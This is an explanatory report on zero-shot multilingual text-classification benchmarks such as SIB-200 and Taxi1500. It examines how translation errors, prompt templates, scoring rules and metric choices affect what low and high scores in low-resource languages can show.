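# Zero-shot evaluation of large language models on text classification in hundreds of languages: what the scores can and cannot show

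## How a language model classifies text without examples, and what a low score is taken to mean

Zero-shot text classification sorts texts into categories with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user gives the model an instruction, a list of categories and the text, and the model replies with a category. "Zero-shot" means that the instruction contains no solved examples and that nobody trains the model further for the task. The method suits comparisons between languages because researchers need only test sentences with known answers in each language, not training data. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports one such test in 205 languages.

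Scores tend to be lower in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training. In *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 scored 76.6% in English and an average of 29.2% across 34 languages of the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Yoruba and Zulu. A gap of that size may reflect how little the model knows of those languages, as readers often assume, but several other things can produce the same gap.

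*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviews 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and finds no agreed definition. The most common criterion is a lack of data, but some papers use the number of speakers or the availability of software tools instead. Quechua is described as low-resource even though it has millions of speakers.

### One sentence from start to finish

SIB-200 has seven labels: science/technology, travel, politics, sports, health, entertainment and geography. The correct label for the invented test sentence "The team scored two goals in the last ten minutes and won the match" is sports.

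A researcher first inserts the sentence into a template, the wording that stays the same for every test item. A simple template would consist of a question about which of the seven topics the sentence belongs to, a list of the topics, and an instruction to answer with the topic alone. Published templates vary. The one Beyene and colleagues used ends with "Return only the category, no other text". In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) began the reply themselves with "The topic is:", so the model only had to finish it.

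The tokeniser then cuts the whole prompt into tokens, the units a model processes, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has a number, and the model receives only the numbers. It uses them to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats the process until the model produces a signal to stop. The result for the English sentence is probably "Sports".

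A scoring rule turns the model's reply into a label, for example by ignoring capitals and full stops and looking for an exact match with one of the seven labels. Under this rule, "football" would be an invalid answer, which usually counts as wrong. Other rules skip the written reply and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the seven labels. The scoring program then records a 1 if the label is correct and a 0 if it is not.

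In Haitian Creole, the same sentence is "Ekip la make de gòl nan dis dènye minit yo epi li genyen match la." The rest of the prompt usually stays in English. Adelani and colleagues, Beyene and colleagues, and Al Ali and colleagues all used an English template for every language in this task. So the model reads a Creole sentence inside an English instruction and has to reply with an English word.

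A good recent model would probably manage it. When a model fails, the 0 can come from any stage. The model may reply "espò", the Creole word for sport, which a bilingual reader would accept but an English-only scoring rule would mark wrong. It may write a paragraph that mentions both sports and entertainment. The tokeniser may break "dènye" into fragments that were rare in the model's training data. The translation may be bad. Or the model may have learned too little Creole to tell what the sentence is about, which is how people usually interpret a low score in the results table.

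### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In fine-tuning, researchers change the model's weights by training it on labelled examples, typically thousands. In few-shot prompting, the weights stay the same and the prompt includes some solved examples, usually between 10 and 100 in the GPT-3 tests. In zero-shot prompting, the weights also stay the same, but the prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples. Brown and colleagues conceded that this is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form an answer should take without seeing an example. The same is true of topic labels, since a few solved examples would show the model both the expected format and how the annotators distinguished, say, travel from geography.

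GPT-3 did much worse without examples than with them on several kinds of task. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) suggests that this may be because a bare instruction looks unlike most of the text in the training data. It proposes instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction. The researchers held out all datasets of one task type, trained the model on the others, and tested it on the held-out type. Their model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Chat models now routinely go through this kind of training, so "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no examples, and a model may well have been trained on topic classification before the test. Brown and colleagues had deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

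The second meaning of "zero-shot" applies to cross-lingual transfer. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on labelled data in a source language, then apply it to a target language without further training. "Zero" here refers to the number of labelled examples in the target language, so the model may still have seen hundreds in English. *Multilingual Relation Classification via Efficient and Effective Prompting* (2022) uses "zero-shot" in both senses in a single section, and Adelani and colleagues also use both.

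A model can fall short on a classification task in a language it knows well. On the English sentences, GPT-4 scored 76.6% from a prompt, while XLM-R, a much smaller model, scored 92.1% after fine-tuning on about 700 labelled examples. Weak English is not a plausible explanation for GPT-4's lower score. Adelani and colleagues point out that a full description of the classification criteria is hard to fit into a prompt. The fine-tuned model could learn those criteria from its examples.

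When a study tests several settings, it matters which models it used in each. In *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?*, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2024) used SIB-200 to test zero-shot prompting, prompting with two examples per label, and fine-tuning. But they only fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R and only prompted the other models, so comparing their prompting and fine-tuning results also means comparing different models.

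### Accuracy and macro F1

Two measures dominate. Accuracy is the share of test sentences that receive the correct label:

accuracy = correct answers / all test sentences

Macro-averaged F1 gives each label the same weight, however many sentences carry it. For a label i, let correct(i) be the number of sentences that the model rightly assigns to it, predicted(i) the number it assigns to it rightly or wrongly, and actual(i) the number that truly belong there. Then

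precision P(i) = correct(i) / predicted(i)

recall R(i) = correct(i) / actual(i)

F1(i) = 2 × P(i) × R(i) / (P(i) + R(i)) = 2 × correct(i) / (predicted(i) + actual(i))

macro F1 = the sum of F1(i) over all labels / the number of labels

Accuracy and macro F1 can differ widely. The SIB-200 test set has 204 sentences per language, and 51 of them are about science/technology. In an extreme case, a model that always answers "science/technology" gets an accuracy of 25%. Its F1 is 2 × 51 / (204 + 51) = 0.40 for that label and 0 for each of the other six, so its macro F1 is 0.40 / 7, or about 0.06. Invalid answers lower both measures. They lower macro F1 by reducing the recall of the true label, but they do not change any label's precision.

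Researchers also use the name "macro F1" for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the labels and then combines the two averages (Opitz, 2024, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*). The results of the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends the formula above, because the second can give overly high scores to classifiers that heavily favour some labels. It also recommends that researchers at least state which formula they use.

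Comparing scores across papers therefore takes care. Beyene and colleagues report accuracy, and Al Ali and colleagues report macro F1. Vico and Libovický (2026), in *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography*, report F1, but their recall equals their accuracy for every model and language. That suggests they pooled all the sentences (micro averaging) rather than averaging over labels.

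### Three things a score can be about

The first candidate is understanding of the language, meaning whether the model can get enough meaning from the sentence to tell its topic. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of capability a construct, a social science term for a theoretical quantity that researchers can't observe directly and have to estimate through tests. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence about what it is supposed to measure.

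Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, a person's underlying capacity, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes looking for a language model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and for its performance in its replies to prompts. A model's reply can fail to reflect information that its probabilities contain.

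A model can understand a text and still score low because it doesn't follow the instruction, which requires it to read the template, keep to the list and stop after one label. Vico and Libovický tested EuroLLM, a model with 9 billion parameters, and it scored 0.48 in French and 0.58 in Piedmontese, an endangered Romance language of northwestern Italy with fewer than a million speakers. The researchers saw that, in French, the model often listed all the labels or wrote overly long explanations. This is good evidence that something other than French comprehension lowered the score, so the gap doesn't show that the model knows Piedmontese better than French. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because they had only about 75 labelled sentences. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend testing such skills separately, and found that 21.1% of the 445 benchmarks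 they reviewed require a specific output format.

A score may also be taken to measure how useful a particular combination of model, template and scoring rule is. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports how well three models sorted clinical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. The best F1 was 0.22 in English, 0.33 in Hindi and 0.17 in Punjabi, far below the scores of classifiers that the researchers had trained for the task. They limited their conclusion to zero-shot prompting with a closed list of labels and did not extend it to fine-tuned models. A hospital could reject the prompted models on this evidence without knowing whether they understand Punjabi.

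### From a low score to a missing capability

Many papers draw broader conclusions from low scores. Beyene and colleagues interpret the gap between high- and low-resource languages as a sign that models under-represent low-resource languages. Al Ali and colleagues found that Ministral-3 scored lowest in Amharic, with a macro F1 of around 20 out of 100, and inferred that it supports fewer languages than the other models they tested. This inference had some support, since Ministral-3 also scored lowest in Amharic on a reading-comprehension test with solved examples and no English instruction. Often, though, the only evidence is the score from a single prompt template.

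Written out in full, the argument from a low score runs as follows.

1. The test items and their labels are sound in this language. The translation is accurate, and the label that was right for the original is right for the translation.
2. The score differs from a reference score, such as the English one, by more than chance.
3. The template does not disadvantage this language.
4. The scoring rule recognises the model's answers.
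5. The text reaches the model in usable form, after the tokeniser has cut it up.

Conclusion: the model lacks the capability to classify text in this language.

This is an argument by elimination. If any premise is false, the score no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. For example, a model can be given a bad translation and also know no Amharic. The conclusion is also broader than the evidence, because a capability is what a model can do when asked in some reasonable way, and the score comes from only one way of asking. Premises 3 and 4 have to cover most of that gap. Papers rarely argue for each premise separately. The second is easy to neglect, and only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

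Which premises someone needs depends on what they want to know. A newsroom that plans to use exactly the tested template and scoring rule needs only the first two: sound test items and a difference larger than chance. It can do without the last three because a badly worded template or an unreadable answer would hurt its results just as much in daily use. Someone who wants to say that the model does not understand Haitian Creole needs all five.

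In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models almost only to cast doubt on successes. This habit seems weaker in multilingual testing, where researchers often take both successes and failures at face value.

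A high score is also taken to mean something about the model, namely that it has a good command of the language. Vico and Libovický draw a similar conclusion. Their best model scored 0.82 in Piedmontese and 0.90 in Italian, and they describe the Piedmontese scores as comparable, "meaning that models are able to understand the language". This assumes that the model had to understand the sentence to find the label, when a single familiar word like "gòl" might have been enough. It also assumes that the model had not met the test sentences or their translations in training. Any claim about command of the language in general further assumes that a model that can sort sentences can also use the language in other ways, and Vico and Libovický found that the same models still had trouble writing Piedmontese.

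## How one set of English labels becomes a test in 200 or 1,500 languages

A low score is evidence of a missing capability only if the test items and their labels are sound in that language. The tests that cover the most languages rely on a shortcut called label projection. Researchers label sentences in English only, then copy each label to the translations of that sentence. Every language gets the same questions and answer key, and nobody has to find annotators who read Nuer or Aymara. But a wrong English label is wrong in every language, while a bad translation spoils the test only in that language.

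### SIB-200: four annotators, 205 languages

The sentences in SIB-200 come from FLORES-200, a dataset for testing machine translation. According to *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced it, FLORES-200 has 3,001 sentences from 842 English web articles on Wikinews, Wikijunior (non-fiction for children) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Professionals translated the sentences into about 200 languages. The creators kept 992 sentences private, so 2,009 are public.

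FLORES-200 already had topic tags, but only for whole articles, and Adelani and colleagues noticed that one article could contain sentences on several topics. They therefore labelled every sentence afresh:

1. Four native English speakers, all of them authors of the paper, sorted the 2,009 sentences into 15 categories. One category, "uncategorized", took sentences with too little context, such as "In Berlin, police estimated 6,500 protestors". At up to a minute per sentence, this was about 33 hours' work for each annotator.
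2. A label stood if at least two annotators chose it and the other two did not agree on a different one. This settled 1,695 sentences.
3. The lead annotator decided the other 314. One of them describes how the heart pumps blood, and two annotators had filed it under science and two under health.
4. The team merged science with technology and dropped the uncategorized sentences. They also dropped every category with 80 sentences or fewer, namely business, disasters, crime, education and religion. "Nature" went too, because annotators often confused it with science and geography and because it lowered the scores of the team's own classifier.
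5. They divided the remaining 1,004 sentences into 701 for training, 99 for development and 204 for testing, and copied the labels to the other languages.

| Label | All sentences | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| science/technology | 252 | 51 |
| travel | 198 | 40 |
| politics | 146 | 30 |
| sports | 122 | 25 |
| health | 110 | 22 |
| entertainment | 93 | 19 |
| geography | 83 | 17 |
| Total | 1,004 | 204 |

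Adelani and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. Four annotators form six pairs. Let P(observed) be the share of pairs that agree, averaged over all sentences, and P(chance) the share that would agree if everyone picked labels at random in the overall proportions. Then

kappa = (P(observed) − P(chance)) / (1 − P(chance))

The four annotators reached a kappa of 0.44, usually called moderate agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. If chance agreement were 10%, for example, a kappa of 0.44 would mean any two annotators agreed on about half the sentences.

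The agreement figure covers all 15 categories, including the confusing ones that the team later removed, so agreement on the final 1,004 sentences is probably higher. The fine-tuned XLM-R model's 92.1% in English also suggests that the final labels are consistent enough to learn. Still, some of the labels are debatable. A model that labels a sentence about the heart as health may be marked wrong, and the same answer will then be marked wrong in English, Yoruba and Thai. Because debatable labels lower scores in every language, they are a reason not to treat 100% as the target, but a poor explanation for a gap between English and Yoruba.

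Filtering removed about half of the labelled sentences, including many of the hard ones. A good score on the rest is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would classify real news, which also covers crime, business and religion.

### Taxi1500: Bible verses in 1,504 languages

Professional translation is expensive, which limits how many languages the SIB-200 method can cover. *Taxi1500* (Ma, Imani and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the Bible, which already exists in far more languages. Each verse has the same number in every translation, so labels can be copied from one language to another by verse number. The dataset uses only the New Testament because many low-resource languages have no translation of the Old Testament.

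Choosing the topics took seven attempts. Crowdworkers found some early topics, such as eschatology, too hard to recognise, and others, such as violence and conflict, overlapped. The final six are recommendation, faith, description, sin, grace and violence. Three annotators tested these on a subset of verses, and the team kept the 1,077 verses that fitted exactly one topic and on which at least two annotators agreed. Crowdworkers in the United States then gave each verse ten labels. The team used the most common label for each verse and broke ties at random.

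The team copied the labels to every language with at least 900 of the verses, which gave 1,504 languages from 113 families. The test set has 111 verses. Only 59 of the 1,077 verses are labeled "violence", so a test set with the same proportions would contain about six of them.

Agreement was again 0.44, this time measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for annotators who label only some of the items. For 322 of the 1,077 verses, the winning label got half of the ten votes or fewer. Requiring nine votes out of ten would have raised alpha to 0.83 but left only 233 verses, so Ma and colleagues kept them all. One of their examples for grace is "The Father loves the Son and has given all things into his hand", which a careful reader could also label faith or description. A prompt gives the model only the six label names, or at best a short definition of each.

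Taxi1500 covers about seven times as many languages as SIB-200, but its topics are mostly religious. Ma and colleagues define one of them, "recommendation", as an imperative statement, which is a matter of grammar as much as of subject. A score on one test therefore can't be substituted for a score on the other. Anyone may reuse SIB-200 under an open licence, while copyright on Bible translations meant that Ma and colleagues could release texts in only 670 of their languages in 2023. Other researchers have to gather the remaining texts themselves before they can check a result.

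Bible translations also often use old language. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, note that the spelling in some translations no longer matches current usage, and that Arabic Bibles often include diacritics that modern writers leave out. A model could read today's Arabic newspapers well and still do poorly on such a text. Verses don't always match exactly between translations either.

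Kargaran and colleagues found some indirect evidence that this matters. They measured how closely a language model's internal representation of a sentence matches that of its English translation, first with FLORES-200 and then with Bible verses, and correlated each set of results with the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests. The average correlation was 0.93 with FLORES-200 and 0.88 with the Bible. One of the tests uses FLORES passages, which favours FLORES-200, but the difference also appears on the other two.

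### Whether the label still fits

Label projection gives a sound test if a good translation keeps the topic of the original text, the translations used are good, and each text is in the language named on its file.

A good translation should nearly always keep the topic of the original, since a sentence about a football match in English is still about a football match in Slovak. The best way to check is to have native speakers label the translations without seeing the English labels. In a check of this kind for *skLEP* (2025), a collection of language-understanding tests in Slovak, a native speaker relabelled 100 machine-translated examples from a task of deciding whether one text follows from another, and disagreed with the original label on 11. A second annotator attributed six of the disagreements to the relabeller, three to the original English dataset and only two to the translation.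 In one of those two, the translation had changed "free speech" to something closer to "free expression".

That is reassuring for topic classification, where a small shift in meaning should matter even less. But Slovak is a European language with good machine translation, and the result doesn't apply to languages that even professional translators struggle with.

### Translation errors in FLORES-200

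The FLORES-200 translations went through quality control. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes the procedure for the earlier, smaller version. One company translated the sentences, and another counted the errors and gave each language a Translation Quality Score from 0 to 100. If the score was too low, the translators had to redo the work. According to *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), the assessors read a 20% sample and the pass mark was 90. The need for that paper's corrections shows that translations could pass and still contain errors. For FLORES-200, the creators revised the procedure, and the number of languages that needed retranslation fell from 45 to 10. *No Language Left Behind* lists mistranslation and unnatural wording as the most common remaining errors. It attributes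 them mainly to borrowing from other languages that are prominent in the same communities, overly literal translation and a lack of standard spelling.

In *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) had annotators write and translate reading-comprehension questions about FLORES passages in 122 language variants. The annotators found more faulty translations in the passages. Bandarkar and colleagues call these rare, but more frequent in lower-resource languages, and left the FLORES text unchanged.

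Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, closely examined four languages in FLORES+, the current version of the collection. For each language, a native speaker with translation experience assessed the first 50 sentences. An error counted as critical if it distorted the meaning so badly that the sentence was unusable.

| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score |
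|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 |

All four scores are well below 90. They aren't a strict replication, though, because the FLORES creators never published their formula and Taguchi and colleagues had to devise their own. On a second measure, which accounts for text length, Asante Twi passes with 94. Each language also had only one assessor, and another might have been more lenient.

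For topic classification, the critical errors matter much more than the overall score. The South Azerbaijani translations scored badly mainly because of spelling errors, often a missing invisible character that keeps two letters from joining up, but a human reader would still see what each sentence is about. Errors in Jinghpaw, a language of Kachin State in Myanmar, can remove the topic. One English sentence reports that the police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement, to balance the right to protest with the needs of traffic. Translated back into English, the Jinghpaw version says roughly that some people were told to move sideways and to organise the houses that were blocking the way. Politics would be a reasonable label for the original, but someone who reads Jinghpaw perfectly would have no reason to choose it for the translation, which mentions neither the police nor the protest.

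Some sports terms are hard to translate. The Jinghpaw assessor knew of no widely accepted word for a "goal" in football, so even a skilled translator would have had trouble with a sentence about a team that scored two goals. Neither the Jinghpaw nor the Twi assessor knew how to translate a sporting "season".

In this sample, 26% of the Jinghpaw sentences had critical errors. If the same held for the Jinghpaw test sentences in SIB-200, a model that knew the language perfectly could lose up to 26 percentage points to bad translation. The real loss would probably be smaller, since a garbled sentence about a tennis match may still mention tennis, and 50 sentences give only a rough estimate. The assessor found no critical errors in the Asante Twi sentences, so a low score there needs another explanation. Test items can be sound in one low-resource language and flawed in another, and an average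 over all low-resource languages would not show this difference.

Sometimes the text isn't in the language on the label. *GlotLID* (2023), a paper about software that identifies languages, relays two complaints from users of FLORES-200. One is that the Cantonese data is "completely wrong", although Cantonese should be easy to tell apart from the other Chinese text in traditional characters. In the other, a native speaker of Central Atlas Tamazight, a Berber language of Morocco, confirmed that the text under that name is really Standard Moroccan Tamazight. Kargaran and colleagues removed the first file and renamed the second before running their own experiments. A researcher who skips this step may report a good score for Cantonese that was measured on text in another language. The mistake also distorts any analysis of how scores depend on the amount of training data in each language, because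 it pairs one language's score with another's data.

### Translationese

A translation can be accurate and still not read like something a native speaker would write. Researchers call this translationese. It may follow the original's sentence structure too closely, or use a word that is correct but that nobody would choose. Taguchi and colleagues give several examples from FLORES+. The Japanese sentences use the polite register of conversation and television news, even though the English comes from written articles, for which Japanese normally uses a neutral style. The Twi and Jinghpaw assessors often had to split long English sentences to make them read naturally.

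In SIB-200, only the English text is original, so comparing English with another language also means comparing original with translated writing. Adelani and colleagues say translation could slightly lower performance, and Bandarkar and colleagues warn that scores in other languages may not be directly comparable with those in English.

Translation could lower or raise a model's score. Stilted wording may be harder to classify for a model that learned the language from native writers, but a sentence that keeps its English structure may be easier for a model that learned mostly from English. Comparing two languages that were both translated, such as Yoruba and Thai, avoids comparing translated text with original text, though one translation may still be more literal than the other. Comparisons with English in Taxi1500 also avoid this problem, because the English New Testament is itself a translation.

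There is some evidence that FLORES text differs enough from everyday writing to change results. Taguchi and colleagues trained translation systems on natural, high-quality Jinghpaw text. The systems did poorly on FLORES+ but much better on a separate test the team built from more relevant material. Translationese may not be the only cause, because the Jinghpaw sentences in FLORES+ also contain many plain errors and cover unfamiliar subjects.

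### Breadth through translation, or tests written in each language

Many of the available multilingual tests are translations. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. A language model extracted the details from the papers, and the researchers checked them by hand. They counted each language in each dataset as one instance and found that 56% of the instances were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself and 8% were partly adapted.

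If one counts whole datasets instead, only 35% are translations. The two figures differ because a translated dataset usually covers many more languages than one written from scratch. The 56% may be slightly low, because Uppadhyay and colleagues name IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, as an example of material created from scratch, while Kargaran and colleagues list one of its parts, AfriXNLI, among translated datasets.

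For many languages, the evidence comes from a single benchmark, but the audit's figures for their share are inconsistent. The abstract gives 36%. The main text counts 48 of 219 languages and gives this as 37%, but 48 is only 22% of 219, and 37% would be about 81 languages. The true share could therefore be about a fifth or more than a third. It also depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers chose. They can't have included Taxi1500, which covers 1,504 languages on its own and would add well over a thousand languages to the single-benchmark group.

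The evidence is also weaker for low-resource languages. Tests cover a median of 14 kinds of task for the ten languages with the most resources, but only one to three for most low-resource languages. In the lowest resource class, only about 20% of instances use text originally written in the language, compared with about 40% in the highest. Low-resource languages thus depend most on translation, even though it is most likely to go wrong in them.

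One reason to translate tests is to save labour. Four people labelled sentences for two weeks to produce a topic test in 205 languages, many of which had never had a public test of language understanding. For most of these languages, the realistic alternative was no test at all. Translation also gives every language similar items, so scores can be compared directly, which is why Bandarkar and colleagues chose to translate their questions. If one team collects Yoruba news articles, another collects Swahili ones, and a model scores 10 points lower in Yoruba, the Yoruba articles may simply be harder to classify, or the Yoruba annotators may have been less consistent. A parallel test set largely removes the difference in difficulty, and label projection removes the difference in annotator consistency.

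The case for native tests is that comparable scores are of little use if the tests measure the wrong thing. Uppadhyay and colleagues argue that evaluating a language should involve more than measuring what someone first defined in English. For example, a Jinghpaw speaker who wants a model to sort local news doesn't need it to recognise pit stops and net points, and the news won't read like translated Wikinews. The researchers found that the datasets covering the most languages tend to rely most on translation and be the least rooted in local culture, and they regard some tension between wide coverage and local grounding as unavoidable.

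Both arguments are right, but about different claims. Ranking 200 languages by how well a model handles the same content requires a parallel test, and separately written tests cannot replace it. To find out whether a model works on what people write in Yoruba, an evaluator needs Yoruba text by Yoruba writers. The weakness of translated tests also takes less work to reduce than the debate suggests. At a minute per sentence, a native speaker could relabel all 204 SIB-200 test sentences in one language in under four hours. A second person would have to review the differences, because six of the 11 disagreements in the Slovak check were the relabeller's mistakes. Sentences whose labels no longer fit could then be left out of the scores for both that language and English.

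## What the scores have been, and how to read them against chance, ceiling and sampling error

To interpret a score, even when the sentences and labels are sound, a reader needs to know what a model would score without reading the sentences, what a very good model scores, and how much the result could change with a different sample of sentences. Readers can work out most of this from the published numbers.

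### GPT-4 in 2023

Adelani and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all 205 languages with one English template. For comparison, they fine-tuned XLM-R on only the English training sentences and applied it to the other languages.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | XLM-R, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 76.6% | 92.1% |
| Italian | 62.8% | 81.0% | 90.2% |
| Yoruba | 33.8% | 40.5% | 33.6% |
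| Maori | 45.8% | 60.0% | 32.4% |
| Central Aymara | 15.9% | 6.6% | 39.1% |
| Santali | 1.8% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Average over 21 language families | 43.3% | 48.7% | 69.1% |
| Average over languages | 45.1% | 52.6% | 68.8% |

The two averages differ because the first gives every language family the same weight, so Aymara, the only language of its family in the test, counts as much as all 79 Indo-European languages together.

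Adelani and colleagues concluded that cross-lingual transfer worked much better than prompting for many languages. GPT-4 scored below 70% in 132 languages, and XLM-R in only 81. But GPT-4 was 16.2 points behind XLM-R on average and 15.5 points behind in English alone, so the average gap is weaker evidence about differences between languages than it seems. XLM-R's advantage from its labelled examples probably carried over to most languages. The gap varied much more in individual languages. GPT-4 was far ahead in Maori and Kinyarwanda, which were not in XLM-R's training data, and 36 points behind in Basque, which was.

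GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in 157 languages, but GPT-3.5 was ahead by more than 10 points in five others, including Nuer and Ayacucho Quechua. In Nuer, GPT-3.5 scored 18.0% and GPT-4 scored 7.2%. The newer and stronger model is unlikely to have known so much less Nuer, so something other than knowledge of the language probably affected these scores.

### Newer models in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Beyene and colleagues ran three newer models on the SIB-200 test sentences. They also used one English template and ran it once.

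| Model | Africa | Western, northern and southern Europe | Average over languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.9% | 85.1% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 87.5% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.9% | 88.2% | 83.5% |

They also compared the prompted models with a classifier trained on English labels, as Adelani and colleagues had done, but their classifier was newer and larger than XLM-R. This time the prompted models did about as well as the classifier.

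All three models are now well behind the best ones, but there seems to be no published run of a 2026 frontier model in all 205 languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) still relied on the 2025 regional figures in October 2026. It also gives topic-classification results in which GPT-4.1 scored 89.7% in English and averaged 84.8% across 14 African languages. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 86.8% and 84.9%.

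Gemini's average for those 14 languages is 10 points above its average for Africa in the table. The 14 include Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Zulu but not Nuer, Dinka or Tamazight. The prompts may have differed too, but the choice of languages probably explains much of the difference, so an "African average" can look reassuring or worrying depending on which languages it includes.

The newest scores on SIB-200 sentences come from smaller models. Al Ali and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B in 44 languages. Qwen3-14B had a macro F1 of about 63 out of 100 in its worst language, while Ministral had about 20 in Amharic. They tested the models on the 701 training sentences, which is reasonable when nobody is training a model on them, but the 2025 scores used a different measure and different sentences.

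### Why the 2023 and 2025 averages cannot simply be subtracted

Averaged over languages, GPT-4 scored 52.6% and Gemini scored 83.5% two years later, a difference of about 31 points. Subtracting GPT-4's 48.7% instead gives about 35 points, but that figure is an average over language families and isn't comparable with Gemini's.

The template changed along with the model. The 2023 wording asked whether the text was news about one of the listed topics, which a model could answer with yes or no, while the 2025 wording asked for the topic itself. The European scores give some idea of how much this may matter. GPT-4 scored 77.5% in French, 78.6% in German and 80.6% in Spanish, while GPT-4o averaged 87.5% for western, northern and southern Europe. GPT-4 already knew French, German and Spanish well, so better knowledge of them is unlikely to explain most of the 7-to-10-point gain. Clearer instructions,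 better instruction-following or a different way of reading the answers are more likely reasons.

The rise in African languages is much larger. GPT-4 averaged 29.2% in the Atlantic-Congo languages, which make up more than half of the African languages in the test, and GPT-4o averaged 69.6% for Africa as a whole. Models probably did get better at these languages, but it is hard to say by how much, because a confusing template may lower scores more in a language that the model handles less well. To find out, someone would have to run the same model with both templates.

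Comparing language families between the two studies is even riskier. The average for the Nilotic group was 10.1% in the 2023 study and 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the 2025 paper. The 2023 figure averages five entries: Dinka, Luo, Nuer, and Kanuri in two scripts. The 2025 table by family leaves out more than 90 languages because it includes only those that also appear in a speech test, so its Nilotic figure probably covers Luo alone, where GPT-4 had scored 14.4%. The table also has no Aymaran, Quechuan, Tupian or Mande languages, which were among GPT-4's worst families. These omissions help explain why Gemini's average in that table is 86.7%, about three points higher than its average over all the languages.

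The 2023 and 2025 scores may also use different measures. Accuracy on 204 test sentences must be a multiple of 1/204, or about half a point. The 2025 scores for families with a single language fit this pattern. Japanese, for example, has 89.2%, which is 182 correct answers. The 2023 GPT scores don't fit it. GPT-4 has 76.6% in English, but 156 correct answers would give 76.5% and 157 would give 77.0%. Its 6.6% in Aymara falls between 13 and 14 correct answers.

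Adelani and colleagues call these scores accuracy, but the documentation they published with the dataset does not explain how they calculated the GPT scores. They may have used more than the 204 test sentences, averaged several runs, or reported some form of F1. Until someone settles this, converting a 2023 percentage into a number of correct sentences, or running a statistical test on it, requires guessing.

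### What a model can score without reading the sentence

The usual chance level for seven labels is one in seven, or 14.3%, the average score of a model that picks labels at random with equal probability. But a model that can't read a language may pick one label more often than the others.

Suppose a model ignores the sentence and gives label i with probability q(i). If n(i) is the number of test sentences that carry the label, then

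expected accuracy = the sum of q(i) × n(i) / 204 over all seven labels

This is a weighted average of the labels' shares of the test set, so it can't be higher than the largest share or lower than the smallest.

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any label with equal probability | 14.3% | about 14% |
| Each label as often as it occurs in the test | 16.5% | about 14% |
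| Always "science/technology" (51 sentences) | 25.0% | 5.7% |
| Always "geography" (17 sentences) | 8.3% | 2.2% |

An accuracy of 22% is above the usual chance level, but a model could have reached it by answering "science/technology" nearly every time, so it is no evidence that the model understood anything. GPT-4 scored 25% or less in 40 of the 205 languages. In some of these it may have understood a fair number of sentences and given invalid answers for many others, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether it did that or gave the same answer nearly every time.

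Scores below 8.3% are easier to interpret, because a model that always gives a valid label but ignores the sentence should rarely score that low. Even if it guessed uniformly at random, it would do so in only about one in 200 languages. A model could regularly score below 8.3% by being systematically wrong, for instance by calling sports sentences politics and politics sentences sports, but invalid answers are a much more likely cause. GPT-4 scored below 8.3% in 14 languages, including Santali (0%), Tamazight (1.1%), Dzongkha (1.2%) and N'Ko (3.6%).

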